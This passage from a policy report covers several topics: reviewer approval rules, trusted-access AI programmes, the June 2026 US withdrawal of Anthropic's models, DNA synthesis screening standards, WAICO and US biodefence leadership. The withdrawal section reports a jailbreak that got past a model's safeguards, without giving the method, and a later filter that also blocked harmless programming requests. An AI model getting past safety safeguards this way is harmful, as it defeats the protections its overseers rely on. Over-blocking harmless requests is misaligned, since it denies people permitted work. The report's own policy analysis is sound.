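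| Both of two must approve | 64% | 4% | 72% | 12% |
| Two of three must approve | 90% | 10% | 85% | 15% |

If either of two reviewers can approve a project, instead of both having to, the share of good projects that pass rises by 32 percentage points, and so does the share of bad ones. With these numbers, requiring only one approval is better whenever the total benefit of the good projects submitted would exceed the total harm from the bad ones.

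Suppose 100 groups ask for access to a powerful AI model, and 90 of them have good projects worth $1 million each. Letting either of two reviewers approve a project, instead of requiring both, admits on average 28.8 more good projects and 3.2 more bad ones. This is worthwhile if each bad project causes less than $9 million in damage. If each causes $5 million in damage, the net gain is $68 million when either reviewer can approve and $56 million when both must. At $20 million, the gains are $14 million and $50 million. Above $144 million, even requiring both approvals does more harm than good, and it would be better to refuse everyone.

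Missing good projects matters more when most applicants are trustworthy and mistakes do little harm or are easy to reverse. Software that forecasts hospital admissions, for example, suits a system in which any one of several independent funders or reviewers can approve a project. That system is a poor fit for a method that could help someone start a pandemic, because one bad approval could outweigh the benefits of thousands of good ones.

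When reviewers' judgements are correlated, every rule works more like having a single reviewer. If the second reviewer always agrees with the first, the two rules give identical results and the second reviewer adds nothing. Even partial agreement is harmful for very dangerous projects. In the table, it triples the share of bad projects that pass both reviewers, from 4% to 12%. For safer projects, it means fewer good applicants get a useful second chance. An organisation that wants two approvals should therefore get them from people with different training and information. Like funders sharing a review, they should decide before seeing each other's verdicts.

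A panel of three that decides by majority is less likely than one reviewer to approve a dangerous request or refuse a safe one, if its members judge independently. Sah and Stiglitz (1988) note in *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies* that committees can avoid some of the worst errors of individuals but take many hours of people's time. For an urgent request during an outbreak, those hours could matter more than the improvement in accuracy.

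The number of places an applicant can try also matters. If a bad applicant could approach ten independent reviewers, each with a 20% chance of approving, there would be an 89% chance that at least one approved. Companies with similarly dangerous models would therefore benefit from telling one another about refusals on safety grounds, though a wrongly refused applicant might then be refused everywhere.

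### OpenAI's Rosalind Biodefense and Anthropic's Project Glasswing

Trusted access falls between publishing a dangerous capability and keeping it secret. A company gives only approved users access to the model and runs it on computers it controls, so it can cut off anyone it should not have approved. It cannot take back what that person has already learned, but approving the wrong person is easier to contain than publishing a method or releasing a model for anyone to download.

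OpenAI introduced GPT-Rosalind, a model for life-sciences research, in April 2026 and opened the Rosalind Biodefense programme in May. The programme has two tracks. Under the first, OpenAI pays for developers to use the model to build defensive tools, such as early detection systems. The second gives access to selected agencies of the United States and allied governments with approved work in public health or biodefence. Companies that want the model for ordinary research have a separate route with its own review.

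Universities, non-profits, small and medium-sized companies and government-affiliated groups from any country can apply for free access to a model under OpenAI's *Rosalind Biodefense Program*. They have to describe their project and team, and explain how they will prevent misuse and control who uses the model. OpenAI decides which applications to accept, on a rolling basis. It does not give detailed feedback on rejected applications, but applicants can revise and resubmit them. The published terms offer no appeal to anyone outside the company.

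The first users, like CEPI, were well-established institutions. The American government's Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory combines AI with supercomputer simulations and laboratory tests to look for medical treatments. The Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory plans to use the model to screen modified enzymes. A small group in a poor country may have an equally good idea but find it harder to prove that its staff and computers are secure.

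OpenAI's *Biodefense in the Intelligence Age* (2026) subjects admitted users to monitoring and expert review, and allows the company to narrow or revoke their access. It also rules out help with dangerous research that makes pathogens more harmful. OpenAI wrote these terms without an official American process to follow. Buntz reports that, about a week before the launch, President Trump postponed an order that would have created a government review of powerful models. However, OpenAI says it briefed the White House and several agencies on its approach.

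Anthropic's Project Glasswing does something similar for computer security. It began in April 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview, a model so good at finding software flaws that the company considered it too dangerous for general release. Anthropic named 11 outside launch partners, including Apple, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and admitted over 40 other organisations. By June the partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026).

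Anthropic then added about 150 organisations from more than 15 countries to the project, including providers of power, water and healthcare. It chose organisations for which an attack on their software would be catastrophic, and estimated that for most of them a major attack could affect over 100 million people. Each organisation had to meet Anthropic's security requirements. *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026) describes the project as invitation-only, so an organisation that Anthropic had overlooked could not count on a formal application to get in.

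It makes sense to start with the most important software, because a repair to a widely used program protects everyone who installs it. But Anthropic thinks hundreds of thousands of organisations and individuals will probably need the most advanced tools. If 200,000 needed them, about 200 partners would be only 0.1% of that group. No committee could examine that many applicants individually, so wider access would need automatic checks or safeguards strong enough for a public release.

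The benefit of a single company withholding a model is also temporary. In June, Anthropic expected many other developers to have similar models within 6 to 12 months, and warned that some could release them without safeguards. Glasswing gave its partners a head start, which is useful only if they repair the flaws they find. Anthropic reported that checking, disclosing and repairing flaws had already become slower than finding them.

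### The June 2026 withdrawal of Anthropic's models

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released two versions of a newer model. Claude Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for the public, while Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a few Glasswing partners. Three days later, the American government forced the company to withdraw both.

The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Trump administration reignites its feud with Anthropic over latest AI models* (2026) reports that officials telephoned Anthropic at 1:15 p.m. on 12 June and gave it 90 minutes to take the models down, citing a national security concern that they did not define. At 5:21 p.m. the company received an order imposing export controls. It would need a licence to supply the models to any other country or to foreigners in the United States, including its own foreign employees, and faced criminal and civil penalties if it disobeyed.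 Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality immediately, so it cut off access for all users.

The administration feared that attackers could get past Fable's safeguards with a jailbreak. David Sacks, who had recently left as the White House's AI adviser, said a trusted partner had reported the problem and that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had refused to fix it. A person briefed on Amodei's conversations denied this and said the company had been happy to discuss the concerns. Several technology firms had spoken to the White House, and people familiar with the matter said a message from Amazon's chief executive had the most influence. Amazon was both a Glasswing partner and an AI developer.

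Anthropic responded the same evening with its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), which complained that the order had given no specific details. It said the technique it had seen demonstrated exposed only a few minor, already known flaws that other public models could also find. Outside testers, including the American government and Britain's AI Security Institute, had helped test Fable's safeguards before release. Nobody had found a universal jailbreak, which would unlock a wide range of dangerous abilities. Anthropic accepted that governments should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted a transparent process set out in law and based on technical facts.

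Later evidence mostly supports Anthropic on the technical point. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reported that every model the company tried could reproduce the one working exploit in Amazon's report, including a much weaker model of its own and Kimi K2.7, a Chinese model. Several American officials also told reporters that a document from Amazon was misleading, because OpenAI's leading model had the same capabilities. The Commerce Department had found no significant concerns in its own tests before the release. But most of the technical detail comes from Anthropic, which was preparing to sell shares to the public and had a lot to lose, and the government did not publish the evidence outsiders would need to judge its case.

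The two sides negotiated daily. On 26 June the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, let more than 100 approved American companies and agencies, including their foreign employees, use Mythos 5 again, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable returned to users worldwide the next day.

By then, Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also blocked more of programmers' harmless requests. It had also agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity and cooperate with the government on future models. Sobhan (2026) reports in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that Lutnick kept the power to reimpose the controls if circumstances changed or the company broke its commitments. In *Anthropic’s AI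 models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, Bove (2026) calls the result an uneasy truce.

With the withdrawal, defenders lost a tool they had only begun to use. More than a hundred technology and security executives asked the government to reverse it, arguing that it had taken the best models away from defenders without any real risk to justify it. In Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026), Camille Stewart Gloster, a former White House cyber official, said that a blunt restriction could slow repairs, divide security teams that include foreign staff and push people towards less visible workarounds.

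The damage was uneven. Heise online's *Anthropic's AI Mythos* reports that Cisco and the security firm Dragos confirmed they still had the older Mythos Preview, while the European Union's cybersecurity agency lost its access. Mythos 5 came back in June for American organisations first, and at the end of the month Anthropic was still negotiating for many of its foreign partners. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) describes allies' cyber capabilities as "stunted by the loss". Some European lawmakers called Washington's power a "kill switch" and wanted Europe to have its own AI systems. It is unclear whether any attack succeeded because of the lost access.

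The order also affected a competitor, OpenAI, which limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to government-approved partners at the administration's request. Within two weeks, a policy that began with one reported jailbreak had changed how two leading companies released their models.

In Sah and Stiglitz's terms, Fable had passed one government review and then failed another. The Commerce Department's testers had raised no serious objection, and the National Security Agency officials responsible for government cybersecurity took no part in the decision. If several parts of a government can each block a release, a supposedly single decider has the same problem as the ten members with vetoes. The order also did not apply to a Chinese model that could reproduce the exploit, so it could not settle the matter worldwide.

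### Company, government or independent panel

The June dispute gives some evidence about companies and governments as deciders. There is less evidence about an independent panel, meaning a group of experts who work for neither the developer nor the agency that would enforce the decision, so the entries for it are mostly predictions.

| Decider | Speed | Knowledge | Appeal | Accountability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
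| Company | Can admit or cut off a user at once | Knows the model and its users' requests, but lacks secret intelligence | Only to the company itself | To owners, customers and regulators; it may profit from saying yes |
| Government | Took four hours to impose controls in June and 18 days to lift them | Has intelligence and expert testers, but may not consult them | By negotiation in June; users had no formal part | To voters and courts, though secrecy makes scrutiny harder |
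| Independent panel | Probably slower, unless some members are always on call | Depends on what companies and agencies share | A second group of members could hear appeals | To whoever appoints and pays it, unless its charter protects it |

A company is best placed to decide routine applications for access to its model because it can see how people use the model and act at once if something looks wrong. But it is a poor final judge of whether its own safeguards are good enough, since a public release earns money and a delay may help a rival. It may also be too strict, and refuse a small charity because checking it costs more than the charity will ever pay.

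A government can draw on the secret intelligence that the proposed fusion centre would pool, but it also has interests other than security. Before the June order, the Defense Department had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after a dispute over military uses of its models, so outsiders could not easily tell how far security explained the order. Neil Chilson, a former technologist at the Federal Trade Commission, expects companies to spend more time competing for political favour if officials can decide case by case. An anonymous legal expert told Bloomberg Government that developers might also become less willing to volunteer their models for government testing, which would leave the government with less information for later decisions.

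A panel would have less to gain from either approving or refusing a request, and a majority of independent members would make fewer mistakes than one official. But it could become just as cautious as a government if people blamed it for every disaster and never noticed the useful projects it had refused. It would also be slow if it had to meet in the usual way. The microbiologists took more than six months to agree on guidelines after their 1974 pause, and that would be a long time for hospitals to go without a security tool.

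These weaknesses differ enough that it makes more sense to divide the decision than to give it all to one body. Companies could admit users under published criteria, and a panel could hear appeals from those they refuse. A government could suspend a model immediately, but it would have to give its evidence to the developer and the panel, and the suspension would lapse after perhaps a week unless the panel confirmed it. Nobody can reverse the publication of a dangerous method or the release of a model that anyone can download, so it would be safer to require approval from both the panel and the government beforehand.

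A suspension should also cover only the users whom the evidence concerns. The jailbreak reported in June was a way around Fable's safeguards. Glasswing's partners already had lawful access to Mythos, which had fewer safeguards, so the jailbreak gave little reason to cut them off. Officials were separately worried that one partner, reportedly a South Korean telecommunications company, was too close to China. They could have asked Anthropic to remove that company while the water utilities and hospitals kept their access.

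## Setting common safety standards

If one AI company sets strict conditions for access to a dangerous model and a competitor sets lax ones, people the first company refuses will apply to the second. The usual remedy is a common standard, a written rule that many organisations apply in the same way. Somebody has to write the standard, get organisations to adopt it, check that they follow it, and revise it as the technology changes. One body could do all of this, but several usually share the work.

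Screening synthetic DNA orders is a useful example because companies and governments have worked on it for about 20 years. Biologists order DNA by sending a commercial supplier a genetic sequence as a text file. Suppliers that screen orders compare them with a list of dangerous sequences and check that the customer is legitimate. Some laboratories make DNA themselves with benchtop machines, which newer rules also cover.

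### How DNA screening became a standard

Private firms started nucleic acid screening. *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) describes how firms wrote screening software in the mid-2000s for suppliers to use voluntarily, and how suppliers then formed consortia. The American government first issued guidance in 2010, which was also voluntary. In 2024 the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) published ISO 20688-2, the first globally negotiated technical standard for screening, but ISO cannot require countries to adopt it.

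A voluntary standard mostly attracts suppliers that care about their reputation. A government can go further by refusing to fund purchases from suppliers that do not comply, but this affects only customers who take its money. A law can bind every supplier in the country's market.

A supplier's formal adoption of a screening standard is weak evidence that it screens well. Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues (2026), in *Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening*, cite a test in which researchers posed as a fictitious organisation and placed orders that should have raised an alarm. Nearly all the suppliers they tried filled the orders, including nearly all those in the main industry consortium, the International Gene Synthesis Consortium. *Developing a Common Global Baseline for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* warns that suppliers have also kept separate lists of dangerous sequences,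 so one may fill an order that another refuses. The paper presents the Common Mechanism, a screening tool meant to give suppliers everywhere the same starting point. IBBIS, a biosecurity non-profit in Geneva, now runs the tool.

Revision has been slow. In May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to replace the American screening rules within 90 days, but they took 15 months longer. A stricter stage of the old rules was due to start on 13 October 2026, three weeks before the replacement arrived. On 2 October, Ram (2026) pointed out in *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook* that the government had still not issued the guidance it had promised suppliers.

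### How many suppliers screen

IBBIS knows of more than 700 suppliers worldwide, but only 69 have screening that can be identified from public information. That is under 10%, but the share of orders screened is probably much higher, because large companies commonly screen and some small ones may do so without advertising it. In interviews across 15 African countries, researchers reported little or no screening by the suppliers they used. Zakaria and colleagues, who include staff of two organisations that offer screening tools, attribute this mainly to cost and a lack of rules, not to opposition.

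Sentinel Bio, a biosecurity funder, wants more than 80% of suppliers to screen both orders and customers by 2030. *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026) adds that 90% of suppliers should recognise dangerous orders in realistic tests, and that an attacker should not be able to tell easily which suppliers might let an order through.

Getting most suppliers to screen orders is not enough on its own. Suppose 80% of suppliers screen, and each of them stops a dangerous order nine times in ten. An attacker who picks one supplier at random succeeds 28% of the time. If the attacker can try three suppliers, and none of them hears about the others' refusals, the chance of success rises to 63%. An attacker who knows which suppliers do not screen will always succeed. The standard therefore needs to cover reporting refusals as well as screening. Certification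 also conflicts with secrecy, because a public list of approved suppliers would help honest customers but would also reveal which suppliers are missing from it.

### American, European and British rules

The White House issued its new DNA screening policy on 5 November 2026. According to NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, anyone who receives federal money for life sciences must buy synthetic DNA, and the benchtop machines that make it, only from certified suppliers. To be certified, suppliers must use a screening tool that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has verified, check their customers, report suspicious orders and keep records for at least eight years. NIST will also test tools and suppliers with simulated attacks. An institution that breaks the rules can lose its funding and be barred from receiving more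 for up to five years.

The policy exempts privately funded laboratories. They carry out an estimated 25% of American research on human pathogens, according to *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs*. A supplier with both exempt and non-exempt customers may choose to screen everyone, but NTI points out that nothing requires it to. A supplier with only private customers has little reason to pay for screening. 王 (2026), in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, a Chinese summary of reporting by *Science*, adds that the policy applies to new benchtop machines but only encourages manufacturers to buy back or replace the many already in use.

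The bill that Senators Tom Cotton, a Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, introduced in January 2026 would close the first gap by directing the Commerce Department to make suppliers screen their orders and customers, whoever funds the customer. National Law Review's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework* (2026) lists two other main provisions: a place at NIST for testing biosecurity tools, and a review of which federal agencies have authority over biosecurity. AEI's *Why Universal Gene Synthesis Screening Protects American Biotech* says the bill also provides for audits and adversarial testing. The House has its own bill, and in mid-November NTI was urging lawmakers to merge the two and pass the result early in the next Congress, which begins in January 2027.

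| Place | Rule | Who must comply | Enforcement | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | White House policy | Recipients of federal life-sciences funding | Tests by NIST; loss of funding | Starting in stages, with full force in October 2027 |
| United States | Cotton–Klobuchar bill | All suppliers to American customers | Audits and simulated attacks | Before the Senate |
| European Union | Biotech Act | All businesses that make or sell synthetic DNA in the EU | National audits; fines of up to 5% of global annual revenue | Proposal, with adoption expected in 2027 |
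| United Kingdom | Screening guidance of 2024 | Nobody, as it is voluntary | None | In use |

Large American suppliers support a law covering the whole market, since it would stop competitors from saving money by skipping the checks. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Mehta and Hopkins, 2026) notes that big companies can afford compliance more easily than small ones, so badly designed rules could also protect them from competition. Coller, a professor of RNA biology at Johns Hopkins University, wants the bill to pass but warns that screening "would have to fail only once", and also argues for a permanent programme to develop vaccines and treatments.

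The new policy relies heavily on NIST, which will write the standards, maintain the list of dangerous sequences and verify the tools, all "subject to the availability of funding". Drew Endy of Stanford University told *Science* that NIST had a lot to do in little time and might not get the money. If NIST fell behind, federally funded laboratories might have too few certified suppliers, or the government might have to postpone the rule. The catalogue of software flaws was similarly vulnerable when it depended on one agency's contract.

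One country's rules can still affect suppliers in other countries. Mehta and Hopkins estimate that Americans buy 30% to 40% of the world's synthetic DNA, and that American rules could affect roughly half of global orders because foreign suppliers want American customers. This is a rough figure, and it assumes rules that cover the whole American market, which only Congress can set. Even then, an attacker could order from suppliers in the other half of the global market.

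### Six considerations from the history of treaties

DNA screening has one international technical standard, which many national bodies enforce. *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (Cihon, Maas and Kemp, 2020) considers whether AI should have a stronger arrangement, in which a single umbrella body has authority over a set of AI issues. It looks for lessons in the history of international agreements on trade, the environment and weapons.

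**Political power** is one argument for a central body. Members of the World Trade Organization (WTO) must generally treat one another equally, and this rule became the foundation of world trade. Environmental treaties have no comparable central body. From 1987 the Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, encouraged the use of hydrofluorocarbons, although they are powerful greenhouse gases, and governments took almost three decades to agree on a correction. But negotiators of environmental treaties also avoided trade measures for fear of breaking the WTO's rules. A powerful AI body could similarly discourage biosecurity agencies from setting stricter rules of their own.

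**Efficiency and participation** are also reasons to have one coordinating organisation. Hundreds of overlapping environmental agreements have left countries paying for separate meetings, reports and secretariats, which is hardest for poor countries. AI bodies also compete for the same few technical experts. A small DNA supplier has a similar problem when several frameworks overlap and nobody on its staff can say which to follow.

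**Slowness and brittleness** count against centralisation. In 1947, 19 countries took 8 months to agree to cut tariffs by 26%. The trade talks that began in 1986 involved 125 parties and took 91 months to agree on a 38% cut. The Kyoto Protocol on climate change took three years to negotiate and another eight to enter into force. A central body may also be unable to adapt, as the International Labour Organization found when it tried to reform its rule-making in the 1990s. If a central body fails, everything it covers is affected, whereas a group of separate institutions fails completely only if they all fail together. Cihon and colleagues think good design can reduce these risks, for example by making rules expire unless members renew them.

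**The trade-off between strict rules and wide membership** also counts against an umbrella organisation. Negotiators weakened the 2015 Paris Agreement on climate change so that the United States could join without a Senate vote, but the country later left. Separate agreements can sometimes include countries that would refuse a complete package. For example, the US-led Asia-Pacific Partnership obtained non-binding climate commitments from countries that the Kyoto Protocol did not bind.

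For DNA screening, wide membership is probably worth some loss of strictness. In a hypothetical market of 700 equal-sized suppliers, if 100 adopt a demanding standard that stops 95% of dangerous orders, an attacker who chooses a supplier at random will fail 14% of the time. If 600 adopt a basic standard that stops 70%, the attacker will fail 60% of the time. For this reason, Zakaria and colleagues recommend starting with basic checks and strengthening them later. They worry that suppliers will give up if governments demand the most advanced methods at once.

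**Forum shopping** means choosing, leaving or creating an institution to get a better result, and it can help or harm. Rich countries resisted a United Nations trade body's attempts to deal with intellectual property, and moved the subject first to another UN agency and then to the WTO, over the objections of developing countries. But campaigners against landmines also left a stalled forum, which led to the Ottawa Treaty banning the weapons. A central body would make both kinds of move harder. Powerful countries have used forum shopping most successfully, so a rule against it would protect weaker countries only if powerful ones obeyed it.

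**Policy coordination** can also favour either a single organisation or separate ones. The WTO has kept trade rules consistent, but it grew out of an earlier agreement and many regional and bilateral treaties that gradually came together. Separate institutions can therefore coordinate without a central body, although this took decades for trade. AI developers may produce several generations of dangerous models in that time.

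The WTO is the paper's best example of successful centralisation, but Cihon and colleagues concede that its success may simply have reflected American power. It has since become an example of brittleness too, because its appeals body stopped hearing new cases in December 2019 after the United States blocked the appointment of judges. The paper draws on selected cases rather than a large sample of institutions, so it is better at identifying risks than at estimating their size.

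Cihon and colleagues conclude that a well-designed body covering a coherent set of issues could be beneficial, but that a bad one, once established, could be "a fate worse than fragmentation". They recommend monitoring whether existing institutions contradict one another, cooperate and fill gaps before deciding whether to create a central body. This advice is sensible if there is time to follow it. It also supports setting separate standards for DNA orders and AI models rather than creating a single body for both, since the two need different experts and tests.

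### China's World AI Cooperation Organization

In 2020 it was only a prediction that powerful countries might stay out of a central AI body, but China has since founded its own. Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) reports that representatives of 29 countries signed the founding agreement on 16 July 2026 in Shanghai, where the organisation (WAICO) will have its headquarters. The number of signatories later rose to 38. In November China became the first of them to approve the agreement, but WAICO was not yet fully operational, according to EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026).

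The World AI Cooperation Organization's stated aim is to make AI "beneficial, safe and fair", but most of its planned work concerns development. Клерк.ру's *Россия стала соучредителем Всемирной организации сотрудничества в области ИИ* lists plans for technology exchanges, joint research and education, and help aligning national strategies. The United Nations secretary-general, António Guterres, attended the launch and said that AI "cannot be governed by a handful of countries", according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026).

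Guey, Bougault and colleagues (2026), in *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)*, compared the proposed organisation with 14 other AI governance bodies and documents in June, before the signing. They scored how strongly each emphasises certain principles, giving 0, 0.5 or 1 for each, and calculated

orientation = (sovereignty + development + openness) − (rights + safety)

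They also scored membership from 0 for a small club to 1 for a body open to every country, and gave one point each for a charter, secretariat, budget, voting rules and defined membership. The table shows seven of the 15.

| Body or document | Orientation | Breadth of membership | Institutional machinery (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| WAICO, as proposed | +2.0 | 1.00 | 1 |
| China's 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative | +1.5 | 1.00 | 1 |
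| UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics | +1.0 | 1.00 | 3 |
| UN dialogue and scientific panel on AI | 0 | 1.00 | 3 |
| Global Partnership on AI | −1.0 | 0.50 | 4 |
| International Network of AI Safety Institutes | −1.0 | 0.25 | 3 |
| EU AI Act | −2.0 | 0.33 | 5 |

Guey and colleagues conclude that no established body combines WAICO's open membership, lack of a political test for members and focus on development. They see WAICO as the start of a second centre of AI governance. The two centres do differ, but the gap they find for WAICO depends on fine judgements in the scoring. UNESCO's recommendation scores only half a point below China's own initiative, so scoring one principle a step higher would have made them equal. The team, most of whom work at Tsinghua University in Beijing, did not test whether other readers would give the same scores.

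They predicted that most members would be developing countries largely absent from Western-led bodies, that membership would have no political conditions, and that few members would also belong to the Global Partnership on AI, which mostly advanced economies founded in 2020. The list of the 29 original signatories in Supercar Blondie's *World AI Cooperation Organization has been formed with 29 countries* fits the first and third predictions. It includes Ethiopia, Laos and Zambia but no member of the G7 group of rich democracies, and only Brazil, Senegal and Serbia had also joined the Global Partnership. The published aims mention no political test, which is consistent with the second prediction. These predictions were fairly safe because China had already said which countries it wanted to attract.

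WAICO has not issued any safety standards, so it is too early to call it a rival standard-setter. Guey and colleagues think it will probably act as "a caucus with an address", where developing countries agree on positions to take to the United Nations. Three countries belong to both groups, so governments need not choose between them.

WAICO nevertheless makes it harder for any one body to set binding rules for the most dangerous AI models. The companies that build the most advanced models are mainly American and Chinese. A body led by the United States and its allies would struggle to bind the Chinese companies, and WAICO has no authority over the American ones. An umbrella organisation could include both countries, but it might have to weaken its rules until both accepted them, as happened with the Paris Agreement. It could instead set strict rules for one side, which would be useful while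 that side had a clear lead but much less useful once the other caught up. Or it could start with narrow technical questions, such as how to run a test, which rivals can agree on without settling who is in charge.

China has no national rules on DNA screening, yet two of its large suppliers, BGI and Tsingke, belong to the International Gene Synthesis Consortium and have attested that they follow its screening protocol. This is somewhat encouraging, because an industry group has obtained commitments that governments have not. However, the performance of the consortium's members in the test with a fictitious customer shows that an attestation can guarantee little.

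### Making separate standards work together

Supporters of separate standards reply that mutual recognition is enough: each country keeps its own rules and accepts the others' certificates. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (Faveri, Shank and colleagues, 2025) calls the broader goal regulatory interoperability, meaning deliberate overlap and consistency between rules. This makes trade easier and gives companies less reason to look for the most lenient regulator. Google's charitable arm paid for the report, and Google would benefit from simpler rules, but the confusion it describes is real. One dataset it cites contains more than 1,400 international standards related to AI.

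Under Mehta and Hopkins's proposal for DNA, American purchasing rules would set a minimum, the ISO standard would supply a common technical language, and trade agreements would commit countries to accept one another's certificates. A supplier in Germany could then pass one audit instead of two. The approach would need no new world body and would survive if one country changed its policy.

Mutual recognition can also spread the lowest standard. Suppose three countries accept one another's certificates, but the first requires suppliers to stop at least 95% of dangerous test orders, the second 90% and the third 60%. A careless supplier can get certified in the third country and sell in all three. To prevent this, the countries would need to send the same disguised test orders to one another's suppliers and stop recognising any certifier whose suppliers kept failing. That requires considerable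 trust, which is more likely between Britain and Canada than between the United States and China.

Common standards are harder to set for AI models than for DNA suppliers. Inspectors can send the same order to two DNA suppliers and see which one fills it. With AI, regulators may agree on what a model did in a test and still disagree about whether it is safe to release. Even within the American government, officials disagreed about Anthropic's Fable in June. Countries could more easily start by recognising one another's test results and letting each government decide how to respond.

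Mutual recognition also doesn't help where there are no standards to recognise. Most of the 700 suppliers have no visible screening, and many are in countries with no rules on it. Zakaria and colleagues suggest subsidised tools, short checklists and a named person at each supplier to handle suspicious orders. An umbrella organisation could pay for these and run the disguised tests without any power over national law. It would also need a host country that suppliers on every side would accept. IBBIS keeps the Common Mechanism in Switzerland for this reason.

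## Leading the response to an emergency

Countries can spend years agreeing on a screening standard, but an outbreak keeps growing while governments decide how to respond. Suppose 100 people have a new virus and the number doubles every three days. A government whose agencies take a week to agree on a response will face about 500 infections. If they take three weeks, it will face 12,800.

Supplies also run short. If ten hospitals bid separately for the same respirators, they push up the price, and the richest hospital may get them even if another has more patients. The public needs consistent instructions too. When two agencies disagree about closing schools, each school can follow whichever advice it prefers.

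One leader can settle such questions quickly, though not always correctly. American health officials advised healthy people against wearing masks until 3 April 2020, when they began recommending them.

### From the first alarm to vaccination

A leader is more useful at some steps of the response than at others.

| Step | What one leader can add | What several groups do better |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing the outbreak | Combining reports that look harmless separately | Watching for illness in many places |
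| Declaring an emergency | Choosing a moment before the evidence is complete | Challenging the decision as evidence arrives |
| Testing patients | Sharing the virus's genetic sequence and setting a minimum accuracy | Designing and making tests |
| Developing vaccines | Paying for large trials and factories in advance | Trying different technologies |
| Allocating scarce doses | Setting one order of priority | Reporting local needs |
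| Vaccinating people | Sending staff and money to places that fall behind | Running clinics |
| Informing the public | Agreeing on the main instructions | Explaining them to people who distrust the government |

An engineered virus could leave less time for the early steps. Natural outbreaks usually start among animals in one area, but Coller warns that the first evidence of an AI-designed pathogen may be patients falling ill, so even a vaccine ready in 100 days could come too late. Coller wants a permanent programme, modelled on Operation Warp Speed, that would keep factories ready between emergencies. Each year, the programme would have to produce a countermeasure to an invented virus in a timed test and publish the result. Coller co-founded an alliance that promotes mRNA medicines, whose makers could gain from such a programme, but the annual test would be useful whatever technology the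 government chose.

### Who leads American biodefence

The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense's *The National Blueprint for Biodefense* (2024) counts 25 federal bodies with biodefence responsibilities: 15 departments, nine independent agencies and the Smithsonian Institution. The commission, a privately funded panel mostly of former senior politicians and officials, argues that the White House has to lead because no department can give orders to another. The count probably exaggerates the difficulty of coordinating them, since the Postal Service and the Department of Education would have little say in most urgent decisions. But health, agriculture, defence, homeland security and intelligence have large roles.

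US presidents have repeatedly created and abolished White House posts to coordinate the response to biological threats. George W. Bush appointed a special assistant for health and biodefence. Barack Obama abolished that post after the 2009 influenza pandemic, appointed a temporary Ebola coordinator, and later set up a directorate for global health security and biodefence in the National Security Council. Donald Trump closed the directorate and then needed a temporary coordinator for COVID-19. Joe Biden reopened it in 2021.

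In December 2022, Congress tried to end this cycle by passing a law that created a permanent Office of Pandemic Preparedness and Response Policy. But the office did not replace the directorate, and the commission says that having to divide the work between them made implementation harder than Congress had realised. The commission wanted the law to name the national security adviser as the overall leader, with a deputy to run biodefence from day to day. It also proposed a single biodefence budget.

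The budget matters because a leader who cannot move money may have trouble getting departments to follow a plan. For years the government did not regularly report what it spent on biodefence. Outside groups had put annual spending at nearly $6 billion. The White House budget office then counted about $12 billion for 2022, but did not show how each agency's spending matched its duties under the national strategy. Spending is hard to track partly because people define biodefence differently.

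GAO, Congress's audit office, found similar problems when it examined the 2018 biodefence strategy. GAO found that the government had not clearly documented roles and responsibilities for making decisions across the whole government. The government updated the strategy in 2022 and changed the leadership structure again. Yet in July 2026, experts at a GAO roundtable were still proposing a leadership group for disease surveillance, partly because it lacked central authority.

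*American Biodefense* (Friedrichs, 2026) presents the conclusions of a working group at CSIS, a Washington think tank. Friedrichs had been the first director of the pandemic office. The group found that no single body was responsible for overseeing biological laboratories, and that several agencies still ran separate surveillance systems. It wanted to restore the biological unit that the intelligence director's office had lost, and to create a White House Office of Biopreparedness inside the National Security Council, with authority to coordinate agencies' budgets. The proposal for a new office suggests that the pandemic office was no longer doing much coordination by February 2026.

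A new office would not solve everything. Every administration since 1996 has published a plan for biological threats, but Congress has never fully funded one and no administration has fully carried one out. The president's 2026 budget request would have cut about $3.4 billion from the $30.3 billion of biodefence funding. The group thinks this figure understates the damage because it leaves out wider cuts to public health and research. A leader could share out the remaining money better, but could not use laboratories that had closed or staff who had left.

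Nobody can test its claim that COVID-19 would have been much less deadly if the United States had quickly adopted the commission's 2015 recommendations. But the record shows that American leadership in biodefence has been unstable, and that adding a new leader without removing an old one can divide authority further.

### The faulty American test

The United States did have a clear leader for one important job in January 2020. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the national public health agency, traditionally developed the first test for a new disease and distributed it to public laboratories around the country.

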